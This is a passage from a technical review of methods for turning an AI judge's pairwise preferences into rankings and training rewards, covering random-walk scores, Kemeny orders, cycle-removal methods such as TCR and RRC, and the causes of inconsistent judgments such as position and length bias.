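For the small groups used in training, however, the theorem has little practical force. With 16 responses, all pairs compared and strengths within a factor of three, its conditions require about 13,000 comparisons of each pair. The simulations are more useful. In tests with 400 items, Rank Centrality's error was almost indistinguishable from that of the maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit, and it ran about ten times faster. Win rates kept a fixed error however often the simulated judge compared each pair, since some items had easier opponents. Four earlier random walks, including one that divides by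 losses as PageRank does, also kept a fixed error. (The simulated judgments came from the Bradley–Terry model, which favours methods built on it.)

A *Washington Post* poll allows a test that doesn't rely on that assumption. Readers compared pairs drawn from 67 political figures and institutions, choosing which had the worse year. When the researchers hid some of the pairs, the rankings from Rank Centrality, the Bradley–Terry fit and the walk that divides by losses changed less than those from win rates and the other three walks. The test measures stability rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the true order.

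### Undefeated responses

A random walk that reaches an undefeated response stays there. In a transitive tournament of four responses, plain Rank Centrality therefore gives the best response a score of 1 and the others 0. If these scores were used as rewards, the second-best response would get the same reward as the worst. Every response gets a positive score only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, which a finite Bradley–Terry fit also requires.

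Eigenvector scores can't rank the responses in such a graph because they are all zero. The last response has no wins, so its score is zero. The third has beaten only the last, so its score is zero too, and so on up to the first. A variant called Katz centrality avoids this by adding a base score to every response.

PageRank's damping lets the walker escape, but an implementation also needs a rule for where the walker goes from an undefeated response, which has no judgment to follow. Hariri and colleagues send it to a random response. Without any other damping, this rule gives the four responses scores of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, which are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The order is correct, but the second-best response falls just below the mean of 0.25, so its advantage is −0.07, compared with +0.45 from win rates.

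Negahban and colleagues repair Rank Centrality by adding ε wins in each direction, a method that can also repair a Bradley–Terry fit. They suggest setting ε to 1 when there is no better information. With one judgment per pair, this lowers the winner's share of the wins from 1 to 2/3, and the transitive tournament of four gets scores of 0.40, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.14.

The correction also helps with items that have few comparisons. On results from the 2002 NASCAR season, the plain method ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second out of 83 drivers. Each had entered only one of the 36 races and finished well. With an ε of 3, they fell to 11th and 12th, and the top places went to drivers who had raced all season.

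### The direction of the arrows

In a preference graph the arrows run from winner to loser, so the walker must move against them. A standard PageRank program follows the arrows, so on an unchanged preference graph it sends the weight to the losers. In the transitive tournament of four, following the arrows gives the worst response 0.48 and the best 0.12. In the four-response example, Rank Centrality with the same reversal gives D 0.4, C 0.3, A 0.2 and B 0.1.

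This mistake is easy to make, and it appears in the literature. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of centrality measures, defines Rank Centrality with a walker that moves from i to j in proportion to how often i beats j. It then says the walker stays longer at items that perform well, but its formula produces the opposite.

Liu and colleagues' pseudocode for their Rank Centrality baseline also moves weight from winners to losers, and it divides each response's outgoing weight by that response's own total instead of a shared constant. If their program matched the pseudocode, the method's low result as a training reward (49.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 51.6 for win rate) is weak evidence about Rank Centrality itself. A quick way to catch the error is to run the program on a transitive tournament and check that the best response ranks first.

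### One wrong judgment at the top

Transitive voting gives a lot of power to judgments about the leading response. Suppose a judge compares every pair among eight responses and makes one mistake, preferring the eighth-best to the best. The eighth-best response loses its other six comparisons and ties for last place in wins, but PageRank with damping 0.85 ranks it second, with a score of 0.230 to the best response's 0.249. The true second-best response scores 0.152.

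Rank Centrality limits the damage because it divides what the eighth response receives by its number of losses, six, but that response still comes fourth, ahead of one with four wins. Setting ε to 1 moves it to seventh, just ahead of the other response with one win. The same correction changes the scores in the four-response example to 0.30 for A, 0.28 for B, 0.22 for D and 0.20 for C. In both examples, the corrected walk does little more than break ties in the win counts, which is probably all one should expect when each pair has a single judgment.

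Damping is a less effective protection. Lowering d moves all the scores closer together, but PageRank still ignores a response's own losses.

### Comparisons with other rules

Hariri and colleagues' 72 rules mostly agreed when each model had 80 attempts per problem. The researchers also ranked the models from one attempt per problem. On the hardest problem set, 21 rules, including several graph-based and voting rules, tied for the best agreement with the ranking by full accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The same 21 rules tied for first when the researchers pooled all four problem sets, with a correlation of 0.865.

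This study is an easy test for random walks. One model beats another on a problem if only the first solves it, and a tie counts as half a win. A model's share of wins against another is therefore one half plus half the difference in their accuracies. The more accurate model always has the larger share, so the pairwise results cannot contain a cycle, and the graph PageRank uses contains no information beyond the accuracies.

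Judgments from a language model are a harder test. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two papers is better from their titles and abstracts. The model compared about 10,000 pairs, or 5% of all possible pairs, among 634 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. The researchers then ranked the papers with eight aggregation rules and compared each ranking with the human reviewers' average scores.

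| Rule | Rank correlation with reviewers | Average precision in the top 20 | Average relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (maximum likelihood) | 0.409 | 0.708 | 0.998 |
| PageRank (d = 0.85) | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.961 |
| Katz centrality | 0.410 | 0.456 | 0.931 |
| Eigenvector score | 0.407 | 0.458 | 0.931 |
| HITS | 0.364 | 0.392 | 0.856 |

Average precision is high when reviewers scored the top-ranked papers above the acceptance threshold. The last column averages eight measures, each relative to the best result on that measure. HITS, another method from web search, gives each page one score for its incoming links and another for its outgoing links.

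PageRank and Bradley–Terry did equally well over the whole list, but PageRank did worse at the top. A few mistaken judgments against leading papers could have caused this by sending too much weight to the papers that beat them, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation. The size of the gap is uncertain because precision in the top 20 depends on very few papers. Two Bayesian versions of the Bradley–Terry fit scored 0.586 and 0.631 on the same judgments, so fitting the same model differently changed the result by up to 0.12, compared with 0.17 for switching to PageRank. Still, all four graph-based rules did worse at the top than all four probabilistic ones, which is a reason to avoid them for picking out the best few responses.

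## Cycles in judgments and what causes them

In the four-response example, D's win over A created a cycle, and the aggregation rules differed in how much credit they gave that win. How much this difference matters in practice depends on how often judges produce cycles and whether the cycles come from mistakes.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Liu and colleagues measure cycles with the cycle incidence rate, the share of response groups whose preference graph contains at least one. They had AI judges compare every pair in groups of four responses from RewardBench 2, a collection of test cases for judges. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For a smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, it ranged from 2.3% to 6.7% across four wordings of the instructions.

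A judge that flipped a coin would do far worse, producing a cycle in 62.5% of groups of four responses. Six comparisons with two outcomes each give 64 possible sets of results. Only 24 of these are transitive, one for each order of the four responses, and the other 40 contain a cycle. The same judge would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three and in nearly every group of eight, so cycle rates are comparable only between groups of the same size.

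Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare the coherence of eight summaries for each of 30 documents. Few groups of three summaries formed a cycle, but each document has 56 such groups, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On one document, Mistral-Small's judgments formed cycles in 30.4% of the groups, more than coin flips would produce on average. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted the questions on which a judge's preferences among three language models' answers were not transitive.

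| Study | Judge | Items per group | Groups with a contradiction | Coin-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four models | 3 | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four models | 8 | 33–50% | over 99.9% |

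Judges also differ a lot in how often they violate transitivity on the same material. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for Qwen2.5-Max, 67.96%, but this is a share of responses, not of groups, and it includes contradictions that involve ties. Yu and colleagues record a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of presentation. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three responses count as non-transitive, even though only one comparison had a winner. A judge that cannot detect small differences could easily give those three verdicts.

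### Random slips

An AI judge usually draws its reply at random from the likely ones, so the same question can get different verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* put each of 29 comparisons to two GPT models 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. The rate was no more than about 5% for half of the comparisons, but above 20% for 28% of them. The order of the two responses varied at random, so some of these changes may be due to position. Making the models always choose their most likely reply reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

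The wording of the instructions matters too. In the same study, switching to a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Repeating a question averages out random errors, but not an effect of wording that is the same every time.

### Order of presentation

Position bias can create cycles too. Suppose a judge always picks the response it reads first. If one prompt shows A before B, another B before C, and a third C before A, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the order is random, the judge's choices are random too. But if a program always lists the responses in the same order, the judge produces a transitive ranking that only repeats that order.

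In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, seeing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, swapping the order left the verdict unchanged in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

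A judge may also change its verdict after a swap because of random error. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) partly distinguishes this from position bias. If a judge picks the better response with probability p in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it picks the first position with probability s regardless of content, they disagree with probability s² + (1 − s)², which is at least 50%. A Gemma model reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, which fits a judge that picks the first response 88% of the time. A reversal rate below 50% could come from either cause.

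Zarei and colleagues also looked for cycles in groups of three summaries where a judge had picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a cycle. But only 15% to 46% of all groups met this condition, and they were probably the ones with the clearest differences between summaries.

Position does not explain every cycle, since Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on questions where swapping the answers changed none of its three preferences. Averaging the verdicts from both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing one order at random, for judges like GPT-4-Turbo that depend less on position. It did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, for which position affected at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of questions.

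### Near-ties

Slips and position effects are most likely to decide a judgment when two responses are about equally good. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 3.98% of questions when the three models it compared differed clearly in ability, and on 8.45% when all three were close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found position bias concentrated in choices between options of nearly equal value. When Gupta and Kumar's judges compared summaries for fluency, one judge produced cycles on 67% of the documents. Nearly all of those summaries were fluent, so they differed little in fluency.

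Zarei and colleagues found only weak signs of this in their own data. Pairs of summaries on which a judge reversed its verdict were barely more similar than other pairs (0.876 against 0.868 on a measure where 1 means identical). But two summaries can be equally good without being similar, so the small difference is not strong evidence against the explanation.

Letting the judge declare a tie can make inconsistency worse. When Zarei and colleagues added the option "Equal", verdicts became less consistent between the two orders in six of eight settings, often because a judge named a winner in one order and said "Equal" in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, but its rate of disagreement between the orders rose from 53% to 70%. Xu and colleagues also found more non-transitivity when they allowed ties.

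The tie option worked better when the judge assessed four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. Together, the analysis and the tie option reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either. Much of this reduction came from judges answering "Equal" in both orders, which they did in 51% to 67% of cases. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. A tie may be the right answer for summaries of similar quality, but it provides little information for ranking them.

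### Competing criteria

Some cycles may involve no mistake at all. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. Repeating the questions or swapping the responses would not remove this cycle. (Pooling the votes of three people with these orders would produce the same one.)

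Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random noise could explain such patterns. If each choice depends on one score per item plus independent noise of the same kind, the chances of winning must satisfy

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{ij},\, p_{jk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if i beats j 70% of the time and j beats k 60% of the time, i beats k at least 70% of the time. Researchers had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four tasks. In nearly every case the violations were larger than noise around a single order could produce, and significant violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of presentation fixed. In a task about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete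 over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found that models' moral choices often fitted no single order.

Chawla and colleagues could often predict a model's choices better by assuming that it switches between several transitive orders. This fits the idea of competing criteria but does not establish it, because the best description of OLMo 3 7B used almost five orders even for its answers about which of two cities has more people, a question with only one relevant criterion.

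None of these studies measures all four causes on the same judgments, so their relative importance is unknown. That importance matters for methods that delete contradictory judgments, which work best when cycles come from random errors. Liu and colleagues assume they do, but acknowledge that their method may discard valid preferences when responses are good in different ways.

### How many errors cycles reveal

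Cycles carry some information about errors. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had two AI judges compare the answers of 20 language models to 80 questions, each in five equivalent wordings. Graphs of these comparisons tended to give rankings further from a public leaderboard when they had more short cycles, counting some that involved ties. Using only the graphs with the fewest cycles brought the final rankings closer to the leaderboard on average, although the humanities ranking moved further away when GPT-5 was the judge.

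Many errors create no cycle. Suppose the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D, and the judge makes one mistake. If it reverses two neighbours, such as A and B, the judgments still fit a consistent order, B, A, C, D. Only a mistake about A and C, B and D, or A and D creates a cycle, so checking for cycles misses half of the six possible single mistakes.

If each judgment independently departs from the true order with probability q, the chance of a cycle is

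$$P(\text{cycle}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{6} N_k\, q^k (1-q)^{6-k}$$

where Nₖ is the number of orders of four items that reverse exactly k of the six pairs: 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1 for k from 0 to 6. At q = 2%, the judge makes no mistakes in 88.6% of groups and makes mistakes that still leave a valid order in another 5.6%, so 5.8% of groups contain a cycle. At q = 14% the figure is 33%, and at 50% it is the coin's 62.5%.

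Liu and colleagues report figures for Qwen3-32B that look very different. They measured accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the response labelled best to one of the three others.

| Instructions to the judge | Cycle incidence rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria, ties discouraged | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| One short instruction, ties discouraged | 6.3% | 84.2% |
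| Four priorities, ties discouraged | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| The same four priorities, tie when in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% |

With the detailed criteria, the judge was wrong 14.3% of the time. Independent errors at that rate would produce cycles in 34% of groups, about five times the observed 6.7%. They would produce cycles in 6.7% of groups if the error rate were only 2.3%. Most of the judge's errors therefore look consistent with each other, as they would if its judgments followed an incorrect ranking.

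The comparison is rough, however. Ties leave gaps in the graph, which reduces the chances for a cycle. If ties were random and made up 8% of the pairs, roughly the average share in these tests, the prediction would fall from 34% to 28%. Accuracy also covers only three of the six pairs in each group, because the data don't include a ranking of the other three responses. It is also unclear how accuracy treats ties, since one description leaves them out while the pseudocode counts them as misses. If they are misses and make up 8% of the pairs, the prediction based on wrong verdicts alone would be cycles in about 15% of groups.

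Random errors may also be concentrated on close pairs, where they create fewer cycles. If all the errors fell on neighbours in the true order, an overall error rate of 14.3% would produce cycles in 14% of groups. That is still twice the observed rate, but also counting ties as misses would bring the prediction below 6.7%. The figures are therefore evidence, but not proof, that most of the errors are consistent.

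The judge identified the better response least often under the instructions that produced the fewest cycles, so a developer who chose instructions by cycle rate would have picked the least accurate set. These instructions differ from the third set mainly in telling the judge to declare a tie whenever it is in doubt, which leaves fewer preferences that could form a cycle. If ties count as misses, they may also explain the lower accuracy.

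### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. It ranks every group from longest to shortest, and it gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the responses. But its verdicts would be right only half the time if length had nothing to do with quality, and its ranking would be backwards if shorter answers were better.

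Real judges tend to prefer longer summaries. In Zarei and colleagues' first set, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. After the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length, the slightly longer one won 57%. Some of the longer summaries in the first set may have deserved to win because they contained more information, so bias may not account for the whole preference.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence of consistent error in *The Comparative Trap*. They used 319 pairs in which one response followed the instructions and the other looked better but did not follow them. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the correct response in only 36% of the pairs. Random errors alone would not push accuracy below 50%, so the superficial qualities must have systematically misled the model. GPT-4o was right in 86% of the pairs, so stronger judges are less easily misled in this way.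 The researchers could detect the problem only because people had already labelled the better response in each pair.

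## Removing cycles to obtain one order

A judge's consistent errors form no cycles, so no method can find them from the preference graph alone. When judgments do form a cycle, every order contradicts at least one of them. One option is to choose the order that contradicts the fewest judgments, called the Kemeny order, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959.

In the four-response example, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The order A, B, C, D contradicts only one judgment, D's win over A. Every other order contradicts at least two, so A, B, C, D is the Kemeny order.

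Finding this order is the same problem as deleting the fewest arrows so that no cycle remains. If we list the responses from top to bottom, judgments that agree with the list are arrows pointing down, and those that contradict it point up. Deleting the upward arrows removes every cycle, because a path that only goes down cannot return to its start. Conversely, once no cycles remain, we can always list the responses so that every remaining arrow points down, and that list contradicts only deleted judgments. Graph theorists call the smallest set of arrows whose deletion removes all cycles a minimum feedback arc set. In the example, this set contains only the arrow from D to A.

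If the judge compares each pair several times, the Kemeny order minimises the total number of contradicted judgments:

$$\min_{\text{orders}} \sum_{i \text{ above } j} w_{ji}$$

where wⱼᵢ is the number of times j beat i. As Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains, only the margins matter. A pair split 3 to 2 costs two contradictions in any order, and ranking it against the majority costs one more. In the earlier example with five judges, X beats Y and Z by 3 to 2 each, and Y beats Z by 5 to 0. The order X, Y, Z contradicts four judgments and Y, X, Z contradicts five, so Kemeny's rule puts X first, as Copeland's does. An item with a majority over every other item always comes first, since moving it to the top can only remove contradictions.

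A statistical argument also supports the rule. Suppose a true order exists and each judgment independently agrees with it with probability p > ½. If that order contradicts k of the N judgments, the probability of the data is pᴺ⁻ᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest when k is smallest. The Kemeny order is therefore the most likely to be the true one if all orders were equally likely beforehand, but its probability may still be low. In the four-response example, if 80% of judgments are right, A, B, C, D has only a 31% chance of being the true order, and D has a 35% chance of being better than A.

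Under this model, a comparison between the best and worst responses is as likely to be wrong as one between two neighbours in the ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is less likely to be wrong, because the chance that the weaker response wins falls as the gap in strength grows.

### Hard in general, easy for small groups

Four responses have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so a computer can simply check them all. Sixteen have about 21 trillion, but checking every order is unnecessary. A program can instead find the fewest contradictions K(S) for each set S of responses, starting with the smallest sets:

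$$K(S) = \min_{i \in S}\Big[K(S \setminus \{i\}) + \sum_{j \in S \setminus \{i\}} w_{ij}\Big]$$

Here i is the response that comes last in S, so the order contradicts every win i has over the rest of S. Eight responses have 256 subsets and sixteen have 65,536, few enough for a computer to process very quickly.

However, the number of sets doubles with each added response, and a much faster exact method probably does not exist. The problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of research have found none. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that the problem is NP-hard for graphs in general. Proving this for tournaments was harder because every pair must have an arrow, which leaves less freedom to encode another hard problem. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) credits three independent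 proofs for tournaments, two of which appeared in 2006.

When each judge ranks all the items, finding a Kemeny order is easy with two judges, because either judge's ranking is a Kemeny order. Peters proved that it is already hard with three, which answered a question from 2001. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the main construction in about four hours, and Peters simplified it and had the proof checked by computer. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that the problem stays hard even if the three judges split 2 to 1 on every pair.

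These results describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of items. Peters's construction uses more than 170 million candidates even for the smallest graph with an edge. For a group of eight or sixteen responses, there is no computational reason to use an approximation.

### The greedy method in TCR

Liu and colleagues call their method Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR). An earlier version of their paper, *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), proposed an exhaustive search for groups of up to ten responses. The later version uses a greedy method that Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993. It fills an order from both ends:

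1. If a response has no wins over the others still left, put it in the lowest free place. Repeat until no such response remains.
2. If a response has no losses to the others still left, put it in the highest free place. Repeat in the same way.
3. If every remaining response has both a win and a loss, put the one with the most wins minus losses in the highest free place, then return to step 1.
4. When the order is complete, delete every judgment that contradicts it.

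TCR then rewards each response with its wins minus its losses among the judgments that remain.

In the four-response example, every response has at least one win and one loss, so the method starts at step 3. A and B tie at +1. If the program picks A, the other three form the consistent order B, C, D. The program deletes only D's win over A, and the rewards are +2 for A, +1 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D.

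If the program picks B first, A, C and D remain in a cycle, each with one win and one loss. Whichever it picks next, the final order contradicts two judgments. For example, if it picks C, the order is B, C, D, A, and the program deletes both of A's wins. A then ties with D for last place. The greedy method therefore finds the Kemeny order only if it breaks its first tie by picking A. A program that breaks ties by list position could give the same response very different rewards depending on where it is listed.

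The table gives the GRPO advantages under four methods.

| Response | Win rate | PageRank (d = 0.85) | TCR, first tie to A | TCR, ties to B, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +0.97 | +1.26 | −0.82 |
| B | +1.00 | −0.29 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.51 | −0.63 | 0.00 |
| D | −1.00 | +0.83 | −1.26 | −0.82 |

Under PageRank, D's win over A is the strongest evidence for ranking D highly, but cycle removal deletes that win as a probable mistake, leaving D with two losses and no wins. Training would therefore make responses like D more likely with PageRank and less likely with cycle removal. The effect of using win rate lies between the two.

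The greedy method has to break a tie in every four-response tournament that contains a cycle. Such a tournament either has the same shape as the example or consists of a cycle of three plus one response that beat, or lost to, all of them. Suppose A beats everyone, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. Deleting any one of the last three judgments removes the cycle, so three orders are equally good and even an exact search has to choose arbitrarily. If the program deletes D's win over B, the rewards for B, C and D are 0, −1 and −2, although the judgments give no reason to prefer any of them. Win rate gives all three the same reward.

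When a group has no cycle, the greedy method deletes nothing, so the reward is wins minus losses, which gives the same advantages as win rate. TCR and win rate would therefore give different training signals only in groups with cycles, and AI judges produced cycles in 5–9% of groups of four.

### Fixing the best-supported judgments first

Repeated judgments can help decide which arrow to delete. In Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), Wang and colleagues ask a model about each pair up to eight times, assigning the responses to the two positions at random. Their program then fixes the majority's verdict on each pair, starting with the largest margin of votes and working down. Fixing A above B and B above C also fixes A above C, and the program discards any later verdict that would close a cycle. Voting theorists call a very similar procedure ranked pairs. A response's reward is proportional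 to the number of responses ranked below it.

Suppose that D beats A by 5 votes to 3 and every other winner in the four-response example wins by 7 votes to 1. The program accepts the five clear verdicts first. These already place A above D, so it discards D's narrow win, and the order is A, B, C, D. The judge was unsure about the discarded verdict, which is a better reason to drop it than a tie-break.

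But if D beats A by 8 votes to 0, the program fixes that verdict first. If it then takes the tied pairs in alphabetical order, the final order is D, A, B, C. This is not the Kemeny order, because it reverses two wins over D, by B and C with margins of 6 each, to keep one win with a margin of 8. Wang and colleagues present the procedure as a fast approximation to the Kemeny order, but one unanimous verdict can be enough to make the results differ. For small groups, an exact search using the votes as weights would avoid this.

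With one vote per pair, all the margins are equal, so the result depends on the order in which the program processes the pairs. Alphabetical order would again put D first. Wang and colleagues used the procedure with eight votes per pair, which makes such ties less common.

TCR deletes a contradicted judgment, while RRC computes rewards as if the other response had won. For the order A, B, C, D, RRC spaces the four rewards equally, so D gets the same reward as a response that lost all three comparisons, even if it won one. Liu and colleagues chose deletion because reversing a correct judgment adds false evidence, whereas deleting it only removes correct evidence.

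### Keeping the cycle as a tie

*BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) leaves cycles in place. Its method ranks search results by having a language model order several documents at a time and adding the resulting judgments to one graph. If a path of wins leads from each of two documents to the other, the method places them in the same tier as equals. When every pair of documents has an arrow, the tiers have a definite order, because any two tiers with arrows in both directions would merge into one. When A beats B, C and D, and those three form a cycle, the method ranks A first and the other three tied, which matches the win counts.

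In the four-response example, however, all four responses belong to one tier. If the tiers supplied the rewards, every response would get the same reward and the group would provide no training signal. The method would lose the five consistent judgments because of one that may be a mistake. The same would happen in a group of any size if the only wrong judgment were that the worst response beat the best. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong arrow can collapse a long chain into a single tier, but they think this is rare with capable models.

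A test on 43 search queries, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, supports the idea that cycles mark similar items. The test measured similarity with BM25, which scores how well a document's words match the query. When the model compared ten documents at a time, BM25 scores within a tier had an average standard deviation of 0.605, against 1.032 for equally large groups of neighbouring documents outside the tier. This is good evidence that the tiers are not arbitrary, although two documents can share many words with a query without being equally useful.

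The number of ties also depended on how many documents were compared at once. With ten per comparison, 100 documents ended up in about 94 tiers on average, and with twenty, in about 85. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to the middle of a long list. If so, some cycles reflect the difficulty of the comparison rather than similarity between the documents.

### Whether the deleted judgments are errors

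TCR deletes judgments on the assumption that most of those it removes are wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that wrong arrows lie on more cycles than right ones. Suppose n items have a true order and each judgment is right with probability p. Take two items that are d places apart, so that d − 1 items lie between them. If the judge wrongly prefers the lower one, each item in between completes a cycle of three whenever the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². If the judge was right about the pair, the item completes a cycle only if both of its own comparisons are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². An item outside the pair completes a cycle with probability p(1 − p) in either case. The expected numbers of three-item cycles therefore differ by

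$$(d-1)\,\big[p^2 - (1-p)^2\big] = (d-1)(2p-1)$$

With eight items and p = 0.8, a wrong arrow between the best and the worst lies on 3.84 such cycles on average, while a correct one lies on 0.24. For two neighbours, d is 1 and the difference is zero. The argument therefore applies to large mistakes but not to mistakes between neighbours, which are probably the most common kind because judges are least reliable when two responses are close in quality. Liu and colleagues also restrict their claim to errors that span much of the order.

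The paper tested the method in a simulation with 8 to 12 items and independent judgments that were right 70% to 90% of the time, running 1,000 trials for each of 25 combinations of item count and accuracy. On average, 85.2% of the deleted arrows were errors, compared with an expected 20.1% for arrows picked at random. This share rose with the number of items, from 76.3% for eight to 91.6% for twelve. Elsewhere, the paper gives a lower range of 50–70% for the method.

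These conditions suit the method well because cycles appeared in 98.9% of the simulated graphs, and each additional item gives more evidence about which arrow is out of place. When Liu and colleagues tested different group sizes, they trained the model on only four to seven responses per prompt.

For four responses, one can calculate exactly how often a deleted arrow is a mistake. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge makes one mistake that creates a cycle. If the mistake is about A and D, only deleting that arrow removes all the cycles at once. If it is about A and C, or B and D, it creates one cycle of three, and deleting any of the three arrows removes it. If the three mistakes are equally likely and ties break at random, an exact search deletes the mistake five times in nine. With several independent errors at a rate of 20%, this falls slightly, to 53%. That is much better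 than picking an arrow at random, but nearly half of the deletions would still remove a correct judgment. TCR's greedy method could do worse, because it can miss the smallest set of deletions.

Real judges do not make independent errors at a uniform rate either. The low cycle rates described above suggest that many of their errors follow a consistent but incorrect ranking. Suppose a judge usually prefers the longer response but occasionally, and correctly, prefers a shorter one. That correct verdict may create a cycle, and deleting it would make the reward follow length more closely.

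Liu and colleagues acknowledge that error rates vary with the difficulty of the prompt, and that TCR may filter out valid preferences when most cycles are genuine, as in the earlier example with three criteria. For future work, they suggest weighting judgments by the judge's confidence, consulting several judges, or checking whether the same circular pattern recurs across many groups.

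## Which pairs to compare and what it costs

The methods above work best when the judge has compared every pair of responses. A group of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight responses require 28 judgments and sixty-four require 2,016. Asking about each pair in both orders to reduce position bias doubles the calls to the judge. Training needs these judgments for thousands of prompts, so researchers have looked for ways to rank a group from fewer comparisons.

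### Connecting the comparisons

Ranking n responses takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because each comparison can join at most two separate sets of responses into one. If no comparison links two sets, nothing supports ranking one above the other, but a program may still produce a ranking. For example, a Bradley–Terry fit that penalizes the squared logarithms of the strengths still has a solution. The comparisons determine only the differences in log-strength within each set, and the penalty is smallest when the log-strengths in each set average zero. The fit therefore rates the two sets as equally good on average, even if every response in one is better than every response in the other.

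Picking pairs at random wastes comparisons. Seven random pairs connect eight responses only 22% of the time, and 14 do so about 98% of the time. Seven planned comparisons, such as one response against each of the others, always connect them.

The shape of the graph also affects how precisely we can estimate differences in quality. Suppose each comparison measures the difference in quality between two responses, with an independent error of variance σ². (Most judges only name a winner, but the effect is similar.) If the judge compares eight responses only with their neighbours in a chain, the estimated difference between the two ends is the sum of seven measurements, so its variance is 7σ². If the judge instead compares one central response with the other seven, the estimated difference between any two of those seven combines two measurements, so its variance is 2σ². With all 28 pairs, HodgeRank's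 least-squares scores reduce the variance to σ²/4.

The larger number of judgments explains only part of this improvement. Repeating each of the seven comparisons with the central item four times also takes 28 judgments, but leaves a variance of σ²/2. Repeating the chain four times leaves 1.75σ². Errors add up along long, thin graphs, which is also why the accuracy bound for Rank Centrality was so loose for items in a ring.

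### Inferring orders by transitivity

A program can make fewer comparisons by assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive, as sorting methods do. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and one judgment can at best halve the number remaining, so sorting the responses can take 16 judgments. A method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 16 for eight responses. Sorting saves more judgments as the number of responses, n, grows, because it takes a number proportional to n log n, while comparing every pair takes a number proportional to n².

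BlitzRank, the search-ranking method that keeps cycles as ties, relies heavily on such inference. Each call to the language model orders 10 or 20 documents, and ordering ten gives 45 pairwise judgments. The program uses these to infer every ordering that a chain of wins implies. It then chooses the next documents from those whose rank is still uncertain, and stops once it has determined how each of the top ten compares with all the others.

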